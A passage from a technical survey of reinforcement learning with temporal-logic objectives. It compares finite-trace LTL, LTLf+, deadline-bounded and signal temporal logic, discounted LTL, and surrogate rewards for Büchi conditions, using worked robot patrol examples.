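Adalat and colleagues (2026) apply end-of-episode rewards to games with several agents. Each agent has its own LTLf formula and a minimum probability with which the formula should hold. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy. The finite horizon guarantees that an equilibrium exists, because one can be found by working backwards from the last step and solving a small game at each state. They note that for games without a horizon, it is an open question whether even approximate equilibria always exist when each of several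 players just wants to reach a target.

To cope with the sparse reward, they replay recorded experience as if the automaton had been in a different state. The robot can then learn from an unrequested delivery what would have happened if a request had been waiting.

They tested the approach on eight games and reported the best-performing agent from each. In seven, the lower end of the confidence interval was above the required probability. The eighth was a harvesting game where an agent had to collect an apple and avoid being zapped by others with probability at least 0.8. It succeeded in 81.7% of episodes, with an interval from 77.4% to 86.0%, so the test was inconclusive. The strategies in that game were also unstable. When each agent trained further against the others' fixed strategies, the gains totaled 0.206, above the tolerance of 0.05.

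*Do It for HER* (2026) extends the language by specifying rewards in a first-order version of LTLf. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) changes where the automaton is used, building LTLf constraints into policies that generate their output one element at a time.

### When the distinction does not matter

Researchers mixed up finite and infinite traces for years, often without harm. De Giacomo and colleagues explain why with a property they call insensitivity to infiniteness. It uses the convention of repeating "end" forever after a finite trace. A formula φ is insensitive to infiniteness if, for every finite trace π,

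π satisfies φ under LTLf if and only if π{end}{end}{end}… satisfies φ under LTL.

One can check this automatically. Let f(φ) be the translation that takes account of "end" and so preserves the finite-trace meaning. Then φ is insensitive exactly when the following LTL formula is true on every infinite trace:

(F end ∧ G(end → X end) ∧ G(end → no other proposition holds)) → (φ ↔ f(φ)).

The left side picks out the traces that stop properly, and the right side requires the plain formula and its translation to agree on them. De Giacomo and colleagues used a model checker to run this test on the standard patterns of DECLARE, a language for describing business workflows. Seventeen of the eighteen patterns passed.

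The one that failed states that task b must not come immediately after task a. Written as G(a → X ¬b), it is false on the one-step trace {a}, because the strong next requires another step, but true once the "end" steps follow. Replacing X with N repairs it. (De Giacomo and colleagues print an equivalence where this formula has an implication, but their counterexample and their repair only work for the implication.)

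"Every request is eventually answered", G(r → F d), is one of the patterns that pass. The added steps contain no requests that would need an answer and no deliveries that could answer an earlier request. The formula is therefore true on the extended trace exactly when every request in the original trace was answered within the original trace.

GF a fails the test because an episode that ends at the charger satisfies it under LTLf but not once the "end" steps are added. GF a is equivalent to G(true → F a), a response formula whose trigger, unlike a request, holds at every step. Each "end" step therefore requires a later visit to the charger, which never occurs.

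A formula can pass the test without keeping its full meaning on infinite traces. The four-clause version of the patrol task passes because it is false on every finite trace and on every infinite trace that stops. The only traces that satisfy the formula are those on which the robot patrols forever, and the test does not cover them.

### Quantifying over prefixes

The main objection to writing every task in LTLf is that no formula can require a robot to visit a and b infinitely often, because LTLf formulas are evaluated on finite traces. A designer can require two rounds of the patrol with F(a ∧ F(b ∧ F(a ∧ F b))), but a robot that parks after the second round still satisfies the formula.

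Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, reply by keeping LTLf and adding quantifiers over the prefixes of an infinite trace. For an LTLf formula Φ:

- ∀Φ means that every prefix satisfies Φ;
- ∃Φ means that some prefix does;
- ∀∃Φ means that infinitely many prefixes do;
- ∃∀Φ means that all but finitely many do.

These are Manna and Pnueli's four classes, with LTLf formulas used to test the prefixes. The patrol task becomes ∀∃F(a ∧ last) ∧ ∀∃F(b ∧ last), which is true when infinitely many prefixes end at the charger and infinitely many end at the checkpoint. These can be different prefixes, so the robot no longer has to be in both rooms at once. Combining formulas from the four classes with "and", "or" and "not" gives LTLf+, which can express exactly what LTL can.

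It makes the automaton easier to build. Each Φ becomes a DFA, which software can reduce to a unique smallest form. For ∀∃Φ, the run must visit the DFA's accepting states infinitely often, and for ∃∀Φ, it must visit the non-accepting states only finitely often. FG a has no deterministic Büchi automaton, but it has a deterministic automaton with this second condition, so no controller has to guess when to commit. The automaton for the whole specification runs these DFAs side by side and combines their conditions.

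Aminof and colleagues proved that every LTL formula has an equivalent in LTLf+ but did not say how to find it. Weinhuber and colleagues supplied the first translation in 2026. The difficult part is translating GF σ when σ takes several steps to complete, for example when σ is p ∧ X F d, "the robot picks up a parcel, which is later at the door".

A single pick-up and delivery satisfies the requirement that infinitely many prefixes contain a completed σ, because every longer prefix contains them too. It can also satisfy the stricter requirement that σ be completed at the last step of each of those prefixes. If the parcel stays at the door, d remains true, so every later prefix also ends with d after the same pick-up.

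Weinhuber and colleagues therefore count only the first prefix at which each starting point completes σ. Their LTLf formula tight(σ) holds when σ is true on a trace but would be false if the last step were removed. GF σ becomes ∀∃F(tight(σ)). Each pick-up now contributes at most one prefix, so infinitely many prefixes pass exactly when σ holds from infinitely many steps. When σ is just a, tight(a) reduces to a ∧ last, which gives the patrol formula above.

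The translation takes linear time only for formulas already in a normal form that combines recurrence and persistence conditions, such as GF a ∧ GF b. For other formulas, normalisation splits the specification into cases, each with a different assumption about which "eventually" conditions will recur forever and which "always" conditions will eventually hold forever. Each operator can double the number of cases, so ten operators can produce 1,024, and the normal form can be exponentially longer than the original. The size of the final deterministic automaton is doubly exponential in the worst case, as with older methods. Weinhuber and colleagues expect practical gains from shrinking the DFAs along the way, and name reinforcement learning as one use, but they leave the practical side to future work.

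LTLf+ does not help a learner score finite episodes. The automaton for ∀∃F(a ∧ last) accepts only if the run visits its accepting state infinitely often. If the robot is at the charger at fifty of the 500 steps in an episode, fifty prefixes pass the test, but the formula requires infinitely many, and LTLf+ has no rule for turning that count into a reward.

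## Putting a deadline on eventually

Designers who want a robot to keep returning to its charger usually know roughly how long it can stay away. *Tractable Reinforcement Learning of Signal Temporal Logic Objectives* (Venkataraman, Aksaray and Seiler, 2020) gives the example of a drone that must recharge every 15 minutes of a two-hour mission to avoid crashing. If the designer puts that limit into the formula, a finite episode is enough to check it. A visit one step late counts as a failure if the deadline is hard, but is only worth less than an early visit if the deadline is soft.

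### Formulas with time limits

Bounded LTL adds step limits to the temporal operators. F[0,k] φ holds at step t if φ holds at some step from t to t + k, and G[0,m] φ holds at step t if φ holds at every step from t to t + m. The limits add no expressive power, since F[0,2] a is equivalent to a ∨ X a ∨ XX a, but they make such formulas much shorter.

Signal temporal logic (STL) applies the same idea to measured quantities and real time. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) defines its propositions as comparisons μ(s) ≥ c, where μ is a function of the state, and gives each temporal operator a time interval. The interval's upper end may be infinite, so STL can also express plain GF a. A finite episode can settle the formula only if the designer chooses finite intervals.

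In *Q-Learning for Robust Satisfaction of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Aksaray, Jones and colleagues (2016) calculate the required trace length by adding the upper ends of nested intervals. They write "visit A and B every 3 minutes" over a 10-minute mission as G[0,7](F[0,3] A ∧ F[0,3] B), which needs a trace of 7 + 3 = 10 minutes.

For an episode w₀w₁…wₙ, the bounded version of GF a is

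G[0,n−k] F[0,k] a.

The robot must reach the charger within k steps of every step that leaves room for a full window, so the outer operator stops at n − k. If it ran to step n, with shorter windows near the end, the last window would contain only step n, and the robot would again fail whenever it finished the episode away from the charger.

With mₜ as the robot's margin at step t, the robustness is

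min over t from 0 to n − k of (max over t′ from t to t + k of mₜ′).

The table applies this with k = 2 to the two six-step episodes where the returning robot's unbounded score was −1 and the late robot's was +1.

| Window | Returning robot: margins | Highest | Late robot: margins | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps 0–2 | 2, −1, 3 | 3 | −3, −3, −3 | −3 |
| Steps 1–3 | −1, 3, −2 | 3 | −3, −3, −3 | −3 |
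| Steps 2–4 | 3, −2, 1 | 3 | −3, −3, −3 | −3 |
| Steps 3–5 | −2, 1, −1 | 1 | −3, −3, 1 | 1 |

The score is the lowest entry in each "highest" column, so the returning robot now gets +1 and the late robot gets −3, which reverses the ranking they had without the deadline.

The deadline also makes the patrol task possible on a finite trace. The formula G[0,n−k](F[0,k] a ∧ F[0,k] b) requires a visit to each room in every window, but the two visits can happen at different steps.

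### A stronger requirement than GF a

On infinite traces, G F[0,k] a implies GF a for every k, because a robot that is never away for more than k steps in a row must return infinitely often. GF a does not imply G F[0,k] a for any k, because the patrol whose rounds take ten steps, then a hundred, then a thousand satisfies GF a but eventually misses any fixed deadline. The bounded formula is also a safety property, since one window without a visit refutes it.

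In a deterministic environment with finitely many states, a policy with finite memory ends up in a loop. If it satisfies GF a, its longest absence is finite and some k is large enough. In a random environment there may be no such k. Suppose the robot is at the charger with probability 0.1 at each step, independently of what happened before. It returns infinitely often with probability 1. With k = 50, each window covers 51 steps, and the chance that a given window contains no visit is 0.9⁵¹, or about 0.46%. But a 1,000-step episode has 950 overlapping windows, and about 37% of such episodes contain at least one empty window. (With windows of exactly 50 steps, the figure is 40%.)

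The robot fails in about 99% of 10,000-step episodes, and over an infinite run it is certain to fail, after about 2,150 steps on average. The same behaviour therefore satisfies GF a with probability 1 and G F[0,50] a with probability 0.

The bounded test can't prove GF a either, since no finite episode can. It also allows a robot that visits the charger at step n − k to stay away for the last k steps.

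### Choosing the window

Whether a 37% failure rate is a problem depends on where k comes from. The drone's limit comes from its battery, and one long absence causes a crash. GF a was not the real requirement there, so the episode should fail.

A designer who wants GF a, and picks k only to get a usable score, has a harder choice. The window must be long enough for acceptable policies to pass. In the 0.1 example, k = 86 brings the failure rate in 1,000-step episodes below 1%, while 10,000-step episodes need k = 109. The required window grows only logarithmically with episode length, but it also depends on how often the policy visits the charger, which the designer doesn't know before training.

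Travel time sets a lower limit on k. If the charger and the checkpoint are d steps apart, a robot that goes back and forth between them reaches each one every 2d steps, so k must be at least 2d − 1. With a smaller k, every long episode fails whatever the robot does. A robot that starts far from the charger may also miss the first window, however good its policy is, and the designer can allow for this by starting the outer interval later.

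A window that is too long makes the formula too easy to satisfy. With k = 0 the formula is G a, and with k = n it is F a. Once k reaches half the episode, a single visit near the middle falls inside every window and satisfies the formula. The episode has to be many windows long for the score to measure repetition.

### From a score to a reward

The robot can't choose actions well from its position alone, because how urgently it needs the charger depends on when it last went there. Aksaray and colleagues solve this by making the learner's state a record of the last τ steps, where τ is the number of steps in a window. If the environment has m states, there are up to m^τ records.

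Venkataraman and colleagues replace the record with a countdown for each "eventually" that resets to its full value at every visit. With 16 positions and two deadlines of k = 50, there could be 16⁵¹ records, a number with 62 digits, but only 16 × 51 × 51 = 41,616 combinations of position and countdowns. However, the countdowns track whether the robot met a condition but not by what margin, and the method allows at most two levels of temporal operators.

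The simplest reward is the robustness of the whole episode, given at the end. It matches the formula exactly, but it is sparse, like other end-of-episode rewards, and it depends on a single margin. The returning robot's score of +1 is its margin at step 4, and better margins on its other visits would not raise the score.

A bounded formula can fail before the episode ends, so rewards can be given during the episode. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (2026) uses a robustness interval, which contains every score the unfinished episode could still get. Suppose margins always lie between −10 and 3. After three steps, the returning robot's interval is [−10, 3], because the outcome of the last window is still unknown. The late robot's interval is [−10, −3], because its first window has already passed without a visit.

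Aksaray and colleagues instead replace the minimum with a smooth approximation:

min(x₁, …, x_N) ≈ −(1/β) log(e^(−βx₁) + … + e^(−βx_N)).

Here xᵢ is the score of window i, N is the number of windows, and β is a positive constant. The approximation is never above the true minimum and at most (log N)/β below it. For the returning robot, it gives 0.66 with β = 1 and almost exactly 1 with β = 5. For the late robot, it gives −4.10 with β = 1 and −3.22 with β = 5.

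Standard Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, needs a sum of rewards. Aksaray and colleagues therefore drop the logarithm and give a reward of −e^(−βx) at each step, where x is the score of the window that has just ended. In one version, x is the window's robustness. In the other, meant to maximise the satisfaction probability, x is 1 if the window passes and 0 if it fails. They note that a large β makes the approximation closer but slows learning.

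They also state that the second version's satisfaction probability is close to the best possible, with a gap that shrinks to zero as β grows. Venkataraman and colleagues repeat the bound for their countdowns. But the proof assumes that the same policy is best for both the expected sum and the expected logarithm of the sum, which can be false when outcomes are random.

The 0.1 example shows why. For large β, the reward is about −1 for each empty window and almost 0 for each of the others, so the learner minimises the expected number of empty windows. The random robot averages about 4.4 empty windows per 1,000-step episode, but they cluster, and 63% of episodes have none. Suppose the only alternative is a policy that always leaves exactly one window empty. Even if β is increased further, the reward favours this policy because 1 is less than 4.4, although the policy never satisfies the formula.

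In Aksaray and colleagues' experiment, a robot on a 16-cell grid had to visit two diagonally adjacent regions in every window of three steps. Each move went as intended with probability 0.93. After 2,000 training episodes, the policy trained with the pass-or-fail reward satisfied the formula in 73.2% of 500 test runs, compared with 93.6% for the robustness reward. They explain that robustness gives partial credit for nearly succeeding, while a learner with the pass-or-fail reward searches almost at random until it happens to succeed.

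Partial credit can also mislead. *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out that a policy can have high expected robustness by succeeding with a large margin in a few runs and failing in most. For example, a policy that scores +10 in 20% of episodes and −1 in the rest averages 1.2, which is higher than a policy that scores +1 every time, but it satisfies the specification only a fifth as often. The paper therefore maximises the satisfaction probability and uses average robustness only as an additional measure.

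### Recent STL methods

Bozkurt and colleagues translate the formula into an automaton with clocks. When a deadline starts, the program adds a clock to a list, and the learner receives the list along with the environment's state. The reward at each step depends on how much of the automaton is in accepting states. To favour larger margins, the program treats each measurement as slightly noisy, so a robot just inside a region counts as only partly inside it.

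The experiments used five simulated environments, ranging from a cart with a pole to a robotic hand. In each 500-step episode, a point on the robot had to reach a region on one side, then a region on the other, without going too far in either direction. A harder version also required the point to return to the centre within 30 steps of visiting either region. The comparison methods received robustness as a reward at every step. Some took the last 5, 50 or 500 measurements as input, and another used a neural network with memory.

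After 400,000 training steps, the clock method satisfied the harder specification in all or nearly all test episodes. The comparison methods did much worse on it than on the version without the 30-step deadline, even though one of them could see the whole episode. This is good evidence that an explicit clock helps with deadlines, but weaker evidence about recurrence, because the robot could meet the specification by visiting each side once, returning to the centre after each visit, and then staying there.

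Recurrence would also add more clocks to the list, which held at most 50 in the experiments. A robot under G F[0,50] a starts a new window at every step away from the charger, so a long absence could fill the list. But one visit satisfies all the open windows, so only the oldest clock matters, and a single countdown like that of Venkataraman and colleagues would be enough.

*TGPO* (Meng, Chen and Fan, 2025) makes the reward less sparse by choosing visit times in advance. For "reach A and reach B within 160 steps", it might choose step 35 for A and step 120 for B. The robot then gets rewards for approaching the current target, reaching it on time and completing the whole sequence. A learned estimate of future reward guides the search for good visit times. Across five environments, the success rate averaged 31.6% higher than that of the best competing method.

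Meng and colleagues exclude formulas of the form G(F …). They suggest handling them with a separate time variable for each instant that G covers. G[0,450] F[0,50] a would then need 451 variables, although a practical timetable would need far fewer visits because one visit can satisfy many windows.

*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) turns the formula into a tube, a region that moves and changes size over time. Any trajectory that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. For a round tube with centre c(t) and radius r(t), the reward at position x is proportional to r(t) − ‖x − c(t)‖, which is positive inside the tube and largest at its centre. The learner needs to know the time but not the robot's history.

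Training took about an hour for a wheeled robot on a 35-second task and about 15 minutes each for a cart with a pole and a simulated spacecraft. The cart briefly left its tube, and Jagabathula and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not yet offer hard safety guarantees. None of the three tasks involved repeated visits. A tube could pass through the charger repeatedly, but it would roughly fix the time of each visit, so a robot that came at other times would lose reward even if it met every deadline.

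### Deadlines that expire at random

With a hard deadline of 50 steps, a first visit at step 50 passes and one at step 51 fails. Geometric LTL, which Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017, makes the deadline random. At each step, an operator stays active with probability μ and otherwise expires. F a requires a to occur before the operator expires, so if a first occurs at step n, F a holds with probability μⁿ. G a only requires a to hold until the operator expires, so if a first fails at step n, G a holds with probability 1 − μⁿ.

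For GF a, both operators can expire. Roughly speaking, the value is the probability that no inner "eventually" expires unmet while the outer "always" is still active. Shorter gaps between visits raise this probability, but even a regular patrol scores below 1. If the outer operator never expired, the patrol would score 0, because an inner deadline would run out sooner or later.

*Policy Synthesis and Reinforcement Learning for Discounted LTL* (Alur, Bastani and colleagues) describes the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL as unclear. One example is a robot that visits the charger every ten steps, with an inner μ of 0.99. If "eventually" draws a new, independent expiry time from every starting step, the gaps to the next visit add up to 9 + 8 + … + 1 = 45 steps, and the robot meets every deadline in a round with probability 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. If one deadline runs from the first step away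 from the charger until the next visit, the probability is 0.99⁹, or 91%. It is also unclear what happens if the outer operator expires while the robot is still on its way to the charger.

### Discounting the formula

Discounted LTL avoids random expiry times. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman introduced it in 2014 for checking systems against specifications, and Alur and colleagues adapted it to learning. Each formula has a value between 0 and 1 on an infinite trace, and each temporal operator has a discount factor λ below 1. (This discounts the formula itself, whereas the usual approach in reinforcement learning discounts the rewards.) In the version of Alur and colleagues, the main rules are:

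- A proposition has value 1 if it is true now and 0 if it is false.
- ¬φ has value 1 minus the value of φ.
- φ ∨ ψ has the larger of the two values.
- F φ has the largest value of λⁱ times the value of φ from step i, over all i.

G φ is again defined as ¬F¬φ. These rules give λⁿ for a single F a and 1 − λⁿ for a single G a, the same values as geometric LTL with μ = λ. With nested operators, discounted LTL takes maximums and minimums of the values, so the rules remain unambiguous.

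Let gᵢ be the number of steps from step i to the next visit. If G has discount factor λ₁ and F has λ₂, the value of GF a is

1 − max over i of λ₁ⁱ(1 − λ₂^gᵢ).

The term 1 − λ₂^gᵢ penalizes a wait of gᵢ steps, and λ₁ⁱ makes later waits count for less. If there are no more visits, gᵢ is infinite and the penalty is 1 before λ₁ⁱ discounts it. Only the largest discounted penalty affects the value.

Alur and colleagues say that the formula favours traces with more visits at shorter intervals, but it can also rank robots in a surprising order. Take both factors to be 0.99 and consider three robots:

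| Behaviour | Satisfies GF a? | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| Visits at steps 0, 10, 20 and so on forever | yes | 0.914 |
| Does the same until step 250, then never returns | no | 0.914 |
| Arrives at step 50 and stays forever | yes | 0.605 |

The first robot's largest penalty is 0.086, at step 1, when the next visit is nine steps away. The second robot has the same penalty at step 1. Its penalty for leaving the charger permanently, discounted from step 251, is only 0.080. Because this is smaller than 0.086, abandoning the charger does not change the robot's value. The third robot never leaves once it arrives, but its penalty for the initial wait is 0.395.

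Raising λ₁ to 0.9999 makes the logic sensitive to the second robot's departure, and to departures as late as about step 24,500. The designer has to choose this horizon, just as with a hard deadline, but discounted LTL penalizes rare long gaps less than a hard deadline does. The robot that is at the charger with probability 0.1 at each step has a positive expected value, because a long gap in the distant future lowers the value very little.

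With discounting, a good policy can need more memory. Suppose the robot starts at the charger, can leave whenever it likes and can never return. The task G a ∧ F ¬a is contradictory in ordinary LTL, but if the robot stays for k steps, the task's value in discounted LTL is the smaller of 1 − λᵏ and λᵏ. The best choice is to leave after 69 steps with λ = 0.99 and after 693 steps with λ = 0.999, so the policy has to count steps.

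When a formula contains different discount factors, the best strategy may need infinite memory. Alur and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the robot first waits for a random time, then stays at one location for as long as it chooses, then moves to another for good. The robot scores higher by staying longer at the first location and by reaching the second earlier. With discount factors of 0.98 and 0.99, the best stay is about 69 steps after no wait and about 132 after a wait of 100 steps. Since the wait has no upper limit, the robot may have to count arbitrarily high.

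Alur and colleagues show that if every operator in a formula has the same discount factor, the formula can be turned into a reward machine, a finite automaton that gives a reward at each transition. The discounted sum of these rewards equals the formula's value on every infinite trace, so an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise that value. For formulas with several discount factors, Alur and colleagues describe computing an exactly optimal policy as an open problem, even when the environment's probabilities are known.

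In both cases, an algorithm can learn a nearly optimal policy with a guarantee that is impossible for LTL in general. Two infinite traces that agree for long enough from the start have almost equal discounted values. When no discount factor exceeds 0.99, a 500-step episode determines the value to within 0.007. Alur and colleagues use this to prove that an algorithm can, with high probability, have a nearly optimal policy at all but a limited number of steps. The limit depends on the size of the environment and the formula, the desired accuracy and the acceptable chance of failure, but not on the environment's transition probabilities.

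The algorithm in their proof is impractical for long horizons. It cuts the task off after a fixed number of steps, stores every label seen, and gives the formula's value as a reward at the end. For an accuracy of 0.01 with λ = 0.99, the cut-off is 459 steps, and even a single proposition then has 2⁴⁵⁹ possible histories.

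## Keeping the infinite condition and discounting the reward

Deadlines and discounted LTL both change what the formula requires. Other methods keep the ordinary meaning of GF a and put the approximation in the reward. The learner receives a surrogate reward at accepting visits. The designer sets this reward so that maximising the expected return also maximises the satisfaction probability once some parameter is close enough to 1.

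### A reward for every visit

The simplest scheme gives a reward of 1 at every accepting visit and discounts every step by γ. Suppose the robot starts at a junction. The left path is a loop that passes a charger every ten steps, forever. The right path leads to a charger on a rotten platform, where the robot can sit for 50 steps before the platform collapses and the robot never charges again. Only the left turn satisfies GF a.

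Counted from the first visit, turning left gives a discounted return of 1 + γ¹⁰ + γ²⁰ + … = 1/(1 − γ¹⁰), which is 10.5 when γ is 0.99. Turning right gives (1 − γ⁵⁰)/(1 − γ), or 39.5, so the learner turns right.

A larger discount factor fixes this example. With γ = 0.999, the left turn is worth 100 and the right turn 49. But when failure depends on chance, there may be no discount factor that works. In an example from *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023), action A leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. Action B leads with probability α to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. The returns are 1/(1 − γ²) for A and α/(1 − γ) for B, so the learner prefers B whenever α > 1/(1 + γ). (Voloshin and colleagues give the condition as α > 1/2 for every γ,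 which is right only in the limit as γ approaches 1.) With α = 0.9, the learner takes a 10% risk of failure for any γ above about 0.11, although A is certain to succeed. Raising γ makes the problem worse, because it lowers the α above which the learner prefers B.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2018), in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trace the problem to the frequency of accepting visits. A policy that guarantees an accepting visit every ten steps is better than one that has a 50% chance of visiting at every step and a 50% chance of never visiting, but a reward per visit favours the second.

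Hahn and colleagues were criticising a 2014 method by Sadigh and colleagues that used Rabin automata, whose acceptance condition is a list of pairs. A run succeeds if, for at least one pair, it makes the pair's "good" transitions infinitely often and its "bad" ones only finitely often. The method rewards good transitions and penalises bad ones for one pair at a time. Hahn and colleagues show that this fails on a two-by-two grid where a robot must settle forever in either of two good cells and never enter the bad one. The robot can rest or move at random to one of the two neighbouring cells. Both neighbours of the starting cell are good, so moving once and then resting always succeeds. But each good cell has its own pair, and a learner rewarded for only one of them keeps moving until it reaches that cell. If both directions are equally likely, it ends up in the bad cell a third of the time.

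A Büchi condition has no pairs to choose between. With an LDBA, the robot can see which cell it has landed in before it makes the jump that commits it to staying there. The later methods therefore all start from Büchi automata.

### Several places to visit

A separate problem can arise when a translation turns the patrol task GF a ∧ GF b into an automaton with several accepting sets, each of which the run must visit infinitely often (a generalised Büchi condition). If a visit to any set earns a reward, the robot can stay on the charger and collect the reward at every step.

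Hasanbeig, Abate and Kroening (2019), in *Certified Reinforcement Learning with Logic Guidance*, derive their reward from a condition of this kind. Their device, the accepting frontier, is a list of the sets that the run still has to visit. With A for the list and q for the automaton state just reached, it works like this:

- If q belongs to a set in A, the robot earns a positive reward and that set leaves A.
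- If q belongs to no set in A, the reward is 0.
- When the run has visited every set, the list starts again.

After the robot earns the reward for being at the charger, it earns nothing more for staying there until it has been to the checkpoint. The list serves the same purpose as Manna and Pnueli's combined count of rounds. The learner has to observe the list as well as the automaton state.

The frontier determines which visits earn the reward, but not how to weigh early visits against late ones. For GF a there is only one set, so every visit earns the reward, and with ordinary discounting the learner still chooses the rotten platform. Hasanbeig and colleagues report a proof that in finite environments maximising their expected reward is asymptotically equivalent to maximising the satisfaction probability. However, in *Convergence Guarantee of Dynamic Programming for LTL Surrogate Reward*,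 Xuan and Wang (2024) list constant rewards on an LDBA with a constant discount factor among technically flawed earlier designs. Experiments in *Sample Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning from LTL Specifications with Optimality Guarantees* (Shao and Kwiatkowska, 2023) support this criticism. On a task where the easiest accepting visits lead to a dead end, the frontier method failed to converge, while two methods with the repairs described below converged, but slowly.

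### Ending the run at random

Hahn and colleagues turn "infinitely often" into "eventually" by adding a success state to the product MDP. At every accepting visit, the run moves to the success state with probability 1 − ζ and stops there. With probability ζ, a number just below 1, it continues. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching the success state and nothing otherwise, and time is not discounted.

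A run that would make k accepting visits reaches the success state with probability 1 − ζᵏ. A run that would make infinitely many reaches it with probability 1, however long the gaps between visits. With ζ = 0.99, the circular route scores 1 and the rotten platform scores 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 0.395. In the example with actions A and B, each action scores exactly its satisfaction probability, 1 for A and α for B.

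The platform's 0.395 is undeserved, since its satisfaction probability is 0. Hahn and colleagues bound this kind of error. Let a be a policy's satisfaction probability, p(ζ) its probability of reaching the success state, and f the expected number of accepting visits it makes before settling into the part of the environment where it stays forever. Then

a ≤ p(ζ) ≤ a + (1 − ζ)f.

In a finite product MDP, the best satisfaction probability is achieved by some policy that always takes the same action in the same state. There are only finitely many such policies, so there is a gap δ between the best and the next best. If (1 − ζ)f is below δ for all of them, the error is too small to change which policy scores highest. Suppose the only alternative to the platform is a route that satisfies GF a with probability 0.3. With ζ = 0.99 the learner wrongly prefers the platform, but with ζ = 0.999 the platform's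 score falls to 0.049 and the learner chooses the route.

If some policy satisfies the formula with certainty, every ζ works in theory, because only such a policy can score exactly 1. In practice the scores can be too close to tell apart. With ζ = 0.5, a run that makes 20 accepting visits and then fails scores 0.999999. Hahn and colleagues built a test of this problem, in which one action leads through a series of accepting visits to a dead end, while the other leads through a series of states with no accepting visits to a loop that satisfies the task. After 20,000 episodes of 80 steps each, Q-learning with a low ζ gave the two actions equal values. The software then chose between them at random, so the policy succeeded half the time. Q-learning learned the right action only at higher values of ζ, and its estimate for the wrong action did not reach the true value of 0 until ζ was 0.9999.

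Without discounting, "go" and "wait" both have value 1 for a robot next to the charger, so it can keep choosing "wait" and never charge. Hahn and colleagues avoid this by choosing uniformly at random among the actions with the highest value, so the robot is sure to go eventually. A model checker that knew the transition probabilities confirmed the maximum satisfaction probabilities the learner found on their 21 test models, the largest of which had 122 states.

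A more serious drawback is that the reward arrives late. With ζ = 0.9999, the robot makes 10,000 accepting visits on average before it reaches the success state. If each round takes ten steps, the robot needs an average of 100,000 steps to get one reward.

Hahn, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Shaping for Reinforcement Learning with Omega-Regular Objectives*, keep the random ending but give a reward of 1 at every accepting visit until the run ends. Only an accepting visit can end the run, and each does so with probability 1 − ζ, so the probability of reaching the success state is 1 − ζ times the expected number of visits. The expected total reward is therefore the old score divided by 1 − ζ, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged.

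The designer can then remove the random ending too. The run would have continued past i accepting visits with probability ζⁱ, so the designer can let every run continue and give a reward of ζⁱ for the accepting visit that follows i earlier ones. Hahn and colleagues describe this rule as "discount whenever you have earned a reward".

### Two discount factors

That rule simplifies an earlier reward, from Bozkurt, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Control Synthesis from Linear Temporal Logic Specifications using Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, which also discounts the other steps, but much more gently:

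- At an accepting state, the reward is 1 − γB and the discount factor is γB.
- At any other state, the reward is 0 and the discount factor is γ, which is closer to 1 than γB is.

The reward available to a run starts at 1. With γB = 0.99, each accepting visit gives the run 1% of what is left, and discounting between visits slowly reduces the remainder. A run that makes infinitely many visits collects everything except what is lost between visits. A run that makes k visits and then fails collects at most 1 − γBᵏ, as with the random ending.

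The leakage is easy to calculate for a robot that visits an accepting state every n steps. Let G be its return, starting from one of these visits. The robot collects 1 − γB at once. Before the next visit, the discount is γB for the accepting step and γ for each of the n − 1 other steps. From the next visit on, the robot is in the same position as before, so its return from there is G again:

G = 1 − γB + γB γⁿ⁻¹ G.

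Solving for G gives

G = (1 − γB) / (1 − γB γⁿ⁻¹).

With γB = 0.99, γ = 0.9999 and n = 10, G is about 0.92, even though the robot satisfies GF a with certainty. The table gives G for other values of n and γ, with γB fixed at 0.99.

| Steps between visits | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

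In the first column the two factors are equal, and the reward is just the naive one multiplied by 1 − γ.

To see the limit, note that γⁿ⁻¹ is at least 1 − (n − 1)(1 − γ). Substituting this into the formula gives

G ≥ 1 / (1 + γB(n − 1)(1 − γ)/(1 − γB)).

For any fixed n, the right side approaches 1 if the ratio (1 − γ)/(1 − γB) approaches 0. So as both factors approach 1, γ must approach it faster than γB. For example, γB = 1 − √(1 − γ) works, and gives γB = 0.99 when γ = 0.9999. Bozkurt and colleagues proved that whenever the ratio approaches 0 in this limit, the expected return of any policy that depends only on the current product state converges to the policy's probability of satisfying the specification. They also showed that above some threshold for γ, the policy with the highest return has the highest satisfaction probability.

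The proof requires the gaps between visits to have a finite average, which they do for these policies in a finite environment. The patrol whose rounds grow tenfold each time doesn't meet this requirement. It satisfies GF a, but its return is only about 0.04 with γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.9999. This doesn't affect the search for an optimal policy, because a simpler policy always does at least as well.

Bozkurt and colleagues tested the reward on a grid where the robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. In one task, the robot had to reach a safe cell and stay there without entering an unsafe one. The shortest path had a 20% chance of entering an unsafe cell. Q-learning found a longer path that almost surely avoids unsafe cells.

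The other task was a true patrol. The robot had to go back and forth between a baby and the charger, keep out of a danger zone, and tell an adult if it woke the baby. The automaton had 47 states and the product had 940. The learned policy carried out the whole routine. Both experiments used γB = 0.99 and γ = 0.99999.

### Discounting visits but not time

Voloshin and colleagues drop the leakage altogether. Under their eventual discounting, the weight of a reward at step i is γ raised to the number of accepting visits before step i, and the objective is

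V = E[Σ Γᵢ · 1{accepting at step i}], where Γᵢ = γ^(accepting visits before i).

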